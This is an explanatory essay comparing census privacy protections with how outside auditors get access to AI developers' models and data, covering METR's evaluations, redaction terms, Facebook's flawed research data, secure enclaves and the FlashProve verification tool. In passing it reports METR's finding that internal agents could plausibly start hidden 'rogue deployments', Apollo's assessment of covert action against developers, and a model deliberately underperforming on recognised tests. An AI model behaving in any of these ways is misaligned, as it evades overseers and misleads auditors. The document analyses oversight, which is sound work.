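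An auditor could use either method when a developer repeatedly fixes a model and submits it for another safety test. Both assume that the hidden questions are a random sample of the kind of question that matters, so a good score is weak evidence about rare behaviours that the sample misses. They also protect only against what the developer could learn from the scores. If the auditor sends the questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to read them in its logs.

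## Would supervised access to exact material work better?

Query limits, noise and coarse answers all keep the auditor outside the developer's systems. The Census Bureau also lets some outside researchers work with confidential records at secure sites called Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. These records don't have the noise, rounding or blanks that protect a published table.

The Bureau has to approve each project. The researchers then swear an oath of secrecy and face the same criminal penalties as the Bureau's employees if they break it. They work in a closed system, and an official checks each result before it leaves the centre.

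The June 2026 ban on noise does not cover these researchers' own reports, though the Census Bureau requires a disclaimer that the views are theirs. So an economist can still calculate a result from the confidential records and add noise only to the figures that leave the centre.

A similar arrangement would spare an AI auditor most of the difficulties of a noisy interface. The auditor could count the 250 planted documents exactly and read them. The hard part would be deciding, at the end, what the auditor may tell everyone else.

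### A pilot with four companies

In February 2026 METR, a nonprofit AI auditor, began a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot aimed to find out whether AI agents inside those companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR published its findings in May as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and told METR how its staff used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made those deployments highly robust against countermeasures. An auditor with only a public interface could not have judged this, because it depends on unreleased models and the companies' internal security.

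METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. This was an improvement on some earlier agreements, which had required METR to submit its evaluation reports for approval.

METR itself pointed out a serious gap in the pilot. Until a company approved some non-public information for the report, it could leave without anyone announcing that it had taken part. A blank cell in a census table at least shows that the Bureau withheld a figure, but readers of METR's report can't know whether a fifth company joined, disliked what METR found and left. There is no sign that this happened, though readers would see no sign of it if it had. If companies with bad results are the most likely to leave, reports of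 this kind will make the industry look safer than it is.

METR also mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced these choices.

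### Evaluators with company laptops

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work on these terms. Anthropic is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture. It said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see this material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

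Anthropic gives the six members of the METR team equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing in Ukrainian for the news site InternetUA, reports that the team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues.

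Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the agreement defines in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that his company would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of employee-level access, and reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the terms unacceptable. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under a White House accord but does not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

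Each evaluator at OpenAI receives the material its assignment requires. Apollo has six people there for four months to assess whether models could covertly act against their developers' intentions. They will examine training data, unreleased models and records of the changes OpenAI made during training. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. METR can choose its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

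A narrow assignment lets six people with four months investigate a few claims thoroughly, and OpenAI exposes less unrelated material. But an evaluator who finds a clue in one training run may have no right to follow it into another run's records, which an employee could request.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless the company formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This helps keep mistaken casual remarks out of Apollo's reports, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether Apollo can publish things that only an employee would know. If the company declines to attest to something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

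### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

METR has already published one detailed investigation of a developer based on internal evidence. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The work began before Anthropic announced its employee-like access, and the company had a broader right to redact, which covered any non-public information.

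METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people over those eleven weeks. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

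Anthropic showed METR figures from several stages of training, the computing power each stage used, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling this access "unprecedented". But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself.

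Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though this estimate is very uncertain.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
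| Benchmark index, other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark index, models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. At 1.9 times the earlier rate, a year brings nearly as much progress as two years did at the earlier pace. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. A different assumption about how task difficulty is distributed can move the estimate almost anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9.

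METR said the figure of 1.4 may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speed-up. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. They measure employees' own speed, which differs from the company's progress because someone who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a long training run.

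### What Anthropic redacted

METR could freely share its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about forecasts and possible research bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

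METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It did both, and added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but METR said they have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy on scaling, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

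This defence is credible. A competitor could use detailed estimates of algorithmic progress to decide which methods to pursue, and people who already think that AI is developing too fast have little reason to want that. But outsiders need much of the same information to judge whether the acceleration will continue. The public would want to know, for example, whether Anthropic had found a bottleneck that would soon slow its research.

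Some redactions are much easier to accept. In a March review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) examined five redactions individually and thought that disclosing any of them would have harmed Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. Anthropic had attributed one redaction to public safety alone, and METR suggested a more accurate label because it thought the redaction also protected operational security. Reviewing each redaction this way works when the redacted passages are marginal, but it can't replace missing evidence on which the main conclusion depends.

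The terms on which evaluators can publish differ considerably from one arrangement to the next.

| Arrangement | What the developer can remove | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies | Any non-public information about itself | METR noted redactions it judged highly relevant |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic's progress | Any non-public information | That redactions exist and whether findings depend on them |
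| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Information in narrow, predefined categories | Whether it considers a redaction justified |
| Apollo's assessment at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions |

The October terms look better for readers than the November assessment's, but much depends on how Anthropic interprets the categories. If the model architecture category included measures of algorithmic progress, Anthropic could use the narrower right to remove much of the same evidence.

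Describing withheld material can reveal some of it. METR found some of Anthropic's redactions difficult to describe without revealing their contents. In a February 2026 account of its confidentiality measures, METR also warns its staff against confirming that they lack access to something, because a listener can work out the rest by elimination. Statistical agencies have the same problem when they leave a table cell blank and a reader can calculate its value by subtracting the other cells from the total.

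A developer and an evaluator could sometimes agree to publish a rough figure instead of leaving a blank. The research centres already allow something like this when outside researchers add noise to their own results. If the exact rate of algorithmic progress is too sensitive, METR might publish a wide range. This would not help with a description of a new training method, which can't be expressed as a range, and a competitor can learn something even from a rough figure. But it would let readers check whether a measure pointed in the direction METR said it did.

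### Errors that exact material exposes

METR's access did reveal information that was hidden from the public. In its public risk report for August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

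Anthropic's public statement, "less than two", was consistent with 1.97, but a reader could equally have taken it to mean 1.4. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic had in effect coarsened the number and chosen a boundary that made the result sound more comfortable. An auditor who had seen only the coarse version could not have noticed this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

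Access to unreleased models also provided evidence about the rate of progress. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The scores of internal models make that hard to believe. No interface to a public model, however accurate its answers, could have given an outsider those scores.

In May, METR (2026) found a smaller error in a survey of how Anthropic's employees used its models, which the company had used as part of an argument that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR also criticised the survey's size and wording, and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the company's argument. It agreed that the risk was low only because of other evidence, including its own tests. Any noise large enough to protect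 a single response would also have hidden the miscount.

These cases favour exact access because AI auditors often look for a single mistake or a rare event. A census researcher studying incomes across a county can usually tolerate a small random error, but an auditor who wants to know whether a model once tried to deceive its developer needs to read the record of that occasion.

### Readers have to trust the evaluator

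Someone outside Anthropic can't repeat METR's assessment. Another approved researcher can in principle rerun an earlier analysis on the same census records, but AI developers choose who gets access, and so far they have chosen very few people. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, said of METR's team at Anthropic that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

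Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra works at METR but was writing independently. She reasons that researchers have no settled way to measure the risk that people lose control of AI, so an evaluator's verdict depends on difficult scientific judgements. Outside scientists may have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they should be able to judge for themselves what the evidence means.

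Publishing evidence would also help companies learn from one another's safety methods and help outsiders tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra accepts that redactions make complete openness impossible. Six weeks later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic, which fell well short of what she had asked for, though not by METR's choice.

Showing METR's unredacted report to a second reader could reduce the need for trust. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see it and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic for it. Legislators would still need experts to interpret the evidence, but they could use experts Anthropic had not selected.

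The research centres also depend on trust, but their output review creates less of a conflict of interest. An official who reviews a study of wages is protecting the people in the records, and the Bureau usually has little stake in the results. Anthropic reviews findings about itself, so readers have good reason to be more suspicious of its review, even if every redaction is honest.

### Evaluators need the companies' goodwill

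Evaluators like METR can examine a company's internal material only while the company allows it. METR acknowledged in its November assessment that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. During the same project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR could report this but could not make Anthropic complete the check.

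Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is not really independent and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Anthropic likens its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. Gyges also points to METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules that apply to accountants would require many METR employees to withdraw from work on Anthropic.

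Gyges was writing a month before Anthropic gave up its veto over the embedded team's reports, and METR did not act like a captive evaluator in November, when it criticised how the company had described the speed-up to the public and drew attention to the redactions. METR also has some financial independence. It says it is funded by donations, and in August it announced about $71 million in new commitments, according to METR's *Updates*. But Gyges is right that METR cannot demand access, however well funded it is.

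Personal interests are harder to separate. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic had discussed a job there, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. Few people understand how to train an advanced model, and the companies want to hire many of them, so similar conflicts are likely.

Confidentiality can also keep the best-informed researchers quiet while others speculate. Under METR's policy, staff should base any comments about AI companies only on public information. They may report that one company's model did better than another's in METR's tests, but outside official statements they should avoid sweeping claims, such as that no company is close to a particular capability. These rules help METR keep its access.

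### Auditors become targets

An evaluator that works with several developers collects secrets from all of them. Someone who broke into its systems might obtain unreleased models' answers, internal test results and plans that the companies carefully keep from each other. Prosecuting a researcher after a leak would not retrieve the material.

Attackers have already targeted METR's systems. METR (2026) disclosed in August that someone had stolen a key to public models in March and used up a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers systematically probed its public systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and increased its spending on security.

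METR had already limited what any one intruder or employee could see. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can read its answers, and staff call the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even with people who know which company made it. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts most services to approved devices. It also tests its security at least once a year and gets ongoing advice from outside experts.

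Embedding evaluators may reduce this risk, because a team that works in the developer's offices and on its laptops can leave more of the material where it is. The research centres likewise keep census records inside their own system. But evaluators still leave with notes and knowledge, and an attacker who compromises an embedded evaluator's account may gain much of the access an employee has.

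## How can an auditor check that the answers are truthful?

An embedded evaluator can often compare an answer with the original record, but an auditor who works through an interface can't. That auditor needs to know how the interface has altered the answers and whether the answers came from the real model or data. Census users and social media researchers have struggled with these problems too.

### Secret swapping and public noise

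From 1990 to 2010, census users knew that the Bureau swapped households but not how often, and this secrecy was part of the protection. Suppose an attacker finds one person of a rare race in a block's table. If the attacker knows that the Bureau swaps only 1 percent of such households, the record is almost certainly real. If the rate could be anything up to 30 percent, the attacker has much more reason to doubt the record, but so does a researcher who studies small minorities. Knowing a single national rate would not have helped the researcher much, because the Bureau was more likely to swap households that stood out from their neighbours. The researcher would also have needed the rule for choosing those households, which would have helped the attacker too.

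For 2020, the Bureau could publish its code and settings without weakening the protection, so users could work out the variance of the noise in each count. But at first it published only the post-processed tables, not the noisy counts. The errors from post-processing depend on the true counts, which users can't see. For example, removing negative counts can give a hundred empty cells about 100 residents in total, and a researcher who has only the adjusted counts can't tell whether those people exist.

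### The lawsuit over the noisy counts

Dozens of researchers asked the Bureau for the noisy counts in August 2021. In July 2022, Harvard's Election Law Clinic requested them under the Freedom of Information Act on behalf of Justin Phillips, a political scientist at Columbia University. Phillips wanted the file used to produce the 2020 redistricting data and the matching file from the final test on 2010 records.

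The Election Law Clinic at Harvard Law School sued after 116 days without a decision. Its *Complaint* (2022) argued that post-processing may have inflated the population counts of sparse, uniform areas and reduced those of dense, diverse ones. Nobody outside the Bureau could measure this without the noisy counts. The clinic also wanted researchers to have time to influence the plans for the 2030 census.

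In its reply that December, the U.S. Census Bureau (2022) said it had deleted the 2010 file in March to save storage. It had produced about 700 such files during development, each containing 16.6 billion statistics and taking up about 950 gigabytes. It withheld the 2020 file under Title 13 but invited Phillips to apply to study it in a secure research centre.

The Bureau's refusal to release the noisy counts is hard to reconcile with its own account of differential privacy. It calculated its privacy-loss budget for those counts, before post-processing, so by that measure releasing them would leak nothing extra. But the guarantee was weak at an epsilon of 17.14, and post-processing removes a lot of information, so the Bureau had some reason to worry about what an attacker might do with it.

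In January 2023, the Census Bureau's policy committee nevertheless approved the release of new 2010 files, and in March it approved the release of the 2020 files. The Bureau had to recreate the 2010 file, according to the American Redistricting Project. In April, the *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2023) ended the case on the condition that Phillips would get the 2020 redistricting file by 23 August, even if the Bureau had not finished preparing it for the public. The Bureau announced the file's publication on 15 June in *2020 Census Redistricting Noisy Measurement File (NMF)* (2023) and completed the release in October with the file for the more detailed tables (U.S. Census Bureau, 2023).

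The court never decided whether Title 13 justified the refusal. By June 2023, the redistricting data had been out for 22 months, and most states had drawn new districts and held elections in them.

### How to correct for known noise

The noisy counts allowed Kenny and McCartan's team to compare the accuracy of swapping and the 2020 system. Researchers can also use the known variance of the noise to correct their own results.

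Suppose a researcher fits a straight line to see how an outcome changes with the size of a group. The true size is x, but the researcher has only x plus independent noise with variance σ². The noise scatters the points sideways and makes the line too flat:

measured slope = true slope × Var(x) ÷ (Var(x) + σ²)

The researcher can calculate the variance of the noisy sizes, which equals Var(x) + σ². If it is 500 and the published noise variance is 100, the true sizes have a variance of about 400. A measured slope of 0.4 then becomes

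0.4 × 500 ÷ 400 = 0.5

The researcher never needs to see the true sizes, but the corrected slope is less certain than one from exact data. The method fails if σ² is secret, as it was with swapping, or if the errors depend on the true sizes, as they do after post-processing.

Outsiders can check that the Bureau added as much noise as it said. The file contains a noisy population count for each county and another for each tract, so users can compare the county figure with the sum of its tracts. For a typical county with 20 tracts, the published settings imply that the gap should have a standard deviation of about 11 people. If the gaps across many such counties were much larger or smaller, the Bureau's description of the noise would be wrong. But this check would not detect records the Bureau lost before adding the noise, because those people would be missing from both figures.

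### Facebook's missing users

Facebook made a mistake of this kind. In 2018, it agreed to share data with academics through a new consortium, Social Science One, so they could study social media's effect on elections and democracy. The data set covers web addresses that users had shared publicly at least 100 times since the start of 2017. It gives the number of views, clicks, shares and reactions for each address, broken down by country, age, gender and political leaning.

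Facebook added noise to these numbers and told researchers its standard deviation. The political scientists Georgina Evans and Gary King, who had helped found the consortium, adapted the correction for noisy regressions to the data set. Their method also works with several noisy variables, where uncorrected noise can exaggerate an effect or reverse its direction. The corrected estimates have larger standard errors but are right on average.

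The 100-share minimum caused more trouble than the noise. One research team compared the data with a smaller but representative sample and found that the minimum could make fake news look up to four times as common as it was. No formula could have recovered the missing web addresses from the data set itself. But Facebook had disclosed the omission, as METR later disclosed Anthropic's redactions, so the team knew what to investigate.

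A few weeks after that study appeared, Facebook admitted to an undeclared omission in the data. An addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* (2022) reports that the company had accidentally left out American users with no detectable political leaning, roughly half of its US users. Researchers had relied on the data for two years, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021). Facebook apologised to about three dozen of them on a call. Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data* quotes a Washington Post report that the error affected the findings of "an unknown number of academic papers".

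Correcting for noise could not have helped. Suppose political links make up 10 percent of the links politically engaged users see and 2 percent of the links everyone else sees. If the two groups are the same size and see the same number of links, the true share is 6 percent. With the second group missing from the data, a researcher would calculate 10 percent. The noise would barely matter across millions of links, so the researcher would report this wrong figure with a very narrow margin of error.

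Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021) reports that Fabio Giglietto, a professor at the University of Urbino, discovered the problem when he compared the data with Facebook's separate report on its most widely viewed content and found that the two did not match. If Facebook had published only one of them, the error might have lasted much longer. Researchers also needed the company's help to repair the damage. Those who had studied the 100-share minimum accepted an invitation from Facebook's academic partnership staff to find out how the missing users had affected their results.

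### Proving which model answered

An auditor who tests a model over the internet has a similar problem. A developer, or a company that passes requests on to it, could answer with a different model from the one it names. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) warns that judging this from the output alone is unreliable, even when the answers are good. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) adds that an outside evaluator can't confirm that customers get the model it tested.

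Cryptography can tie an answer to a particular model without revealing the model. In outline, a private test could work as follows:

1. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model, a short code that anyone can calculate from the weights. Changing even one weight changes the code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the weights.
2. The auditor publishes a fingerprint of the test questions and the scoring program.
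3. A computer runs the test and produces a certificate that links both fingerprints to the result.
4. Readers check the certificate against the fingerprints. They see neither the weights nor the questions.

The certificate has to come from something that the developer can't manipulate. It can be a secure chip or a mathematical proof.

### Attestable audits

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used secure hardware to run the test in an enclave, a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software inside and signs it with a key that nobody can extract. The developer and the auditor each check the signature, then the developer sends in the encrypted model and the auditor sends in the encrypted test.

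The enclave runs the test and releases only one overall result and a signed statement of which model and test produced it. The statement goes into a public log. Later, a customer can talk to the model in another enclave and receive a signed statement that each reply came from the audited model.

An enclave hides the weights from the auditor and the questions from the developer. Thresholdout can't do this when a test runs on the developer's own servers. But with an enclave, the auditor also can't read the model's answers, so scoring mistakes are harder to notice.

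Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service with a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. The prototype was slow and expensive because Amazon's enclaves could not use a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs language models.

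| | Ordinary GPU | Ordinary processor | Enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 202 | 2.04 | 1.84 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $0.12 | $2.61 | $5.80 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge (%) | 58.9 | 52.6 | 51.4 |

Running the test without a GPU made it about 22 times as expensive. The enclave roughly doubled that, to about 48 times the cost on an ordinary GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that using GPUs with built-in enclaves could bring the total down to about five times.

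The slightly lower accuracy came instead from storing the model's weights less precisely, which the team had to do to fit the model into the available memory. An auditor would therefore be certifying a compressed copy. The enclave can certify that the copy came from the original, but a rare dangerous behaviour might appear in one and not the other.

Everyone also has to trust the company that makes the hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. The developer and auditor could repeat the test on several makers' hardware, so that anyone faking a result would have to compromise all of it. But this would make leaks more likely, because one broken enclave would be enough to expose the model and the questions.

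### FlashProve

Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. Anthropic built it with researchers from EPFL (a Swiss university), MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. It uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that someone carried out a calculation correctly. The proof reveals nothing about the secret numbers in the calculation, which here are the model's weights.

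The developer first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes per model and covers about 16 million requests. After the model answers a request, the software repeats the calculation and produces a proof. The auditor needs only the commitment, the prompt, the answer and the proof.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. It processed about 110 tokens per second on one H100, a powerful Nvidia GPU. Each proof is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 seconds. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. At FlashProve's speed, 1,000 tokens would take about nine seconds.

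Producing a proof still takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model, which is far too much for every customer's request. This is a large improvement since February, when *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reported that the best methods were thousands of times slower than running the model.

An auditor could rely on spot checks. Suppose the developer hands over 30,000 answers before the auditor chooses 300 at random and asks for proofs of them. The proofs would add less to the GPU bill than generating the answers did. If the developer had used a different model for 1 percent of the answers, the auditor would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of them. But if the developer had replaced only the three most dangerous answers, the chance would be about 3 percent.

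The prototype has other limits that matter for audits. Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) explains that FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context and requires a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. The model must also choose the most probable token every time, so it always gives the same answer to the same prompt. An auditor therefore could not use FlashProve to look for a behaviour that appears at random in one answer out of 10,000. Many tasks for AI agents are also much too long for its context limit.

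Accounts differ on how much a single proof covers. Pogorelec describes one proof for a request of 1,024 tokens, while Radar Digital describes one proof for a single output token calculated from 1,024 tokens of context. If Radar Digital is right, a 500-token answer would need 500 proofs, which would take more than an hour on one GPU, going by the batch times in Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026).

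FlashProve itself could also contain mistakes. The team used the proof-checking language Lean to verify the protocol's security, and wrote a slow checking program in Lean as well as a fast one for everyday use. The two programs agreed on every test proof, but Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. Anthropic has published the code, so auditors can inspect it. They should concentrate on the checking program, since a fault there could make them accept a false answer, whereas a fault in the proof-producing software would more likely cause a valid answer to fail.

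An auditor with access to the weights could do a simpler check, which is to run the same prompts again and compare the results. Rounding can make GPUs give slightly different results on repeated runs, but *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce the rounding exactly, so even a small discrepancy would be evidence of a change. This check suits an embedded evaluator better than an outsider, because someone has to run the model on a machine the auditor trusts.

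### What a proof leaves out

A developer could have one model audited and give its customers another, and the certificate from the audit would still be valid. Customers could detect the switch only if at least some of their own answers also came with proofs and they compared the fingerprints. The report on the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes proving which version is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. But a developer may use its most capable models only internally, where no customer can check them.

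The fingerprint of the weights also doesn't cover the rest of the service. A developer could switch off the classifiers that block dangerous requests without changing the proofs. A proof also can't establish that a model behaves outside the test as it did during it. If the model recognises the test and deliberately performs badly, the proof will still be valid, but the answer will mislead the auditor.

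For training data, a certificate could confirm that a search ran on a particular collection and counted correctly, but not that the developer had supplied the whole collection or that the model had learned from it. Facebook could have proved that it added the right noise to its table even though the table left out half of the company's American users. To connect the data to the model, the developer would have to prove that it trained the model as described, and training is a far larger calculation than answering a prompt.

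Auditors can catch some omissions by asking about documents that should be in the developer's collection. If a developer says it trained on a certain public data set, the auditor can pick 1,000 of its documents at random and ask how many are in the collection. If half of the data set is missing, the answer will be about 500, and noise with a scale of 10 won't hide the gap. The developer may have an innocent explanation, such as removing duplicates or low-quality pages, so it should say beforehand how much it removed. The test can't find a source that the developer never mentioned.

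## Who should set the limits on an auditor's access?

Someone has to decide how many answers an auditor should get, weighing what the public would gain from the audit against the harm a leak could do. A proof can't settle this, because it can only show that the answers came from the right model. The Census Bureau faced a similar choice when it set epsilon, and two economists developed a theory of how to make that choice.

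### Accuracy and privacy as shared goods

*An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (Abowd and Schmutte, 2018) treats accuracy and privacy protection as public goods. One person's use of an accurate table takes nothing away from anyone else, and everybody in the data gets the same privacy guarantee. Because individuals can't choose their own epsilon, society has to choose one for everyone. John Abowd was the Census Bureau's chief scientist at the time.

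Technology sets the maximum accuracy possible at each epsilon, and these combinations of accuracy and epsilon form a frontier. An agency that uses a poor method falls short of the frontier and can improve both accuracy and privacy by switching to a better one. For example, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) calculates the national accounts partly from Census Bureau tables that already contain privacy protection. Abowd and Schmutte point out that if BEA used the confidential figures and protected only its own results, the accounts would be more accurate and businesses' data would be better protected. Supervised access for AI auditors offers a similar improvement over a noisy interface, because the protection applies only to what the auditors take out.

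Once an agency is on the frontier, extra accuracy costs privacy. Let I stand for accuracy. If person i gains bᵢ from each unit of accuracy and loses kᵢ from each unit of epsilon, the agency should maximise

Σ (bᵢ · I − kᵢ · ε)

The best point on the frontier is where

dI/dε = k̄ ÷ b̄

The left side is the extra accuracy gained from a small increase in epsilon. On the right, k̄ and b̄ are the population averages of k and b. This means the agency should raise epsilon until the next small gain in accuracy is worth no more to the population as a whole than the privacy lost to get it.

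### Putting a price on privacy

Abowd and Schmutte applied the rule to federal funding for schools with disadvantaged pupils. They imagined that the Census Bureau added Laplace noise to the number of eligible children in each of about 13,000 school districts. More noise would protect the children better but send more money to the wrong districts. They put the cost of lost privacy at $1,400, roughly what identity theft costs a victim who loses money.

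| Choice | Epsilon | Typical funding error per district | Error per pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and accuracy count equally | 2.52 | $2,509 | $0.70 |
| Privacy counts about 15 percent as much as accuracy | 4.74 | $1,334 | $0.38 |
| Very strong privacy | 0.1 | $63,000 | $18 |

The first two rows both follow from the rule and differ only in how much weight the decision-maker gives to privacy, which the theory can't determine.

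It can't supply the $1,400 either. Identity theft is an odd stand-in for the harm of revealing that a child is poor. Abowd and Schmutte present the calculation only as an illustration. In their model, the best epsilon varies with the inverse cube root of the price of privacy. With equal weights, a price of $14 would give an epsilon of about 11.7, and a price of $140,000 would give 0.54. The model also assumes that harm is proportional to epsilon, a fair approximation only when epsilon is small.

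Better numbers are hard to find. Opinion surveys record what people say about privacy, but it is unclear how closely this matches what they do when the risk changes. A few experiments have measured what people would accept in exchange for their commercial data, but Abowd and Schmutte found "virtually no evidence" about the value of public statistics. An average also doesn't show who loses, so a rule that adds up everyone's gains and losses can allow serious harm to a small minority if millions of others each gain a little.

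The benefits and drawbacks of an AI audit are even harder to weigh. Much of the benefit is a lower chance of disaster, and researchers have no settled way to estimate that chance. One drawback is that an audit exposes trade secrets, and the developer, who knows best what they are worth, has a reason to exaggerate their value.

### Policy decisions inside technical work

The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce’s Order on Disclosure Avoidance (DAO 216-26)* (2026) distinguishes decisions about values from decisions about technique. Under this division, accountable officials decide how much risk to confidentiality is acceptable and who should bear it, and statisticians decide which method meets a given limit with the least loss of useful data. The Data Foundation, a non-partisan data policy group in Washington, takes no position on whether the ban on noise should stand.

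People often confuse policy questions with technical ones. Disclosure avoidance is so technical that officials may not notice it involves a policy choice, which leaves the experts to make that choice by default. This is roughly what happened in the 2020 census, when a committee of career executives decided how much of people's privacy to give up for accuracy. The Data Foundation warns that policymakers may also make the opposite mistake, by demanding more than any method can deliver or settling technical questions with blanket rules.

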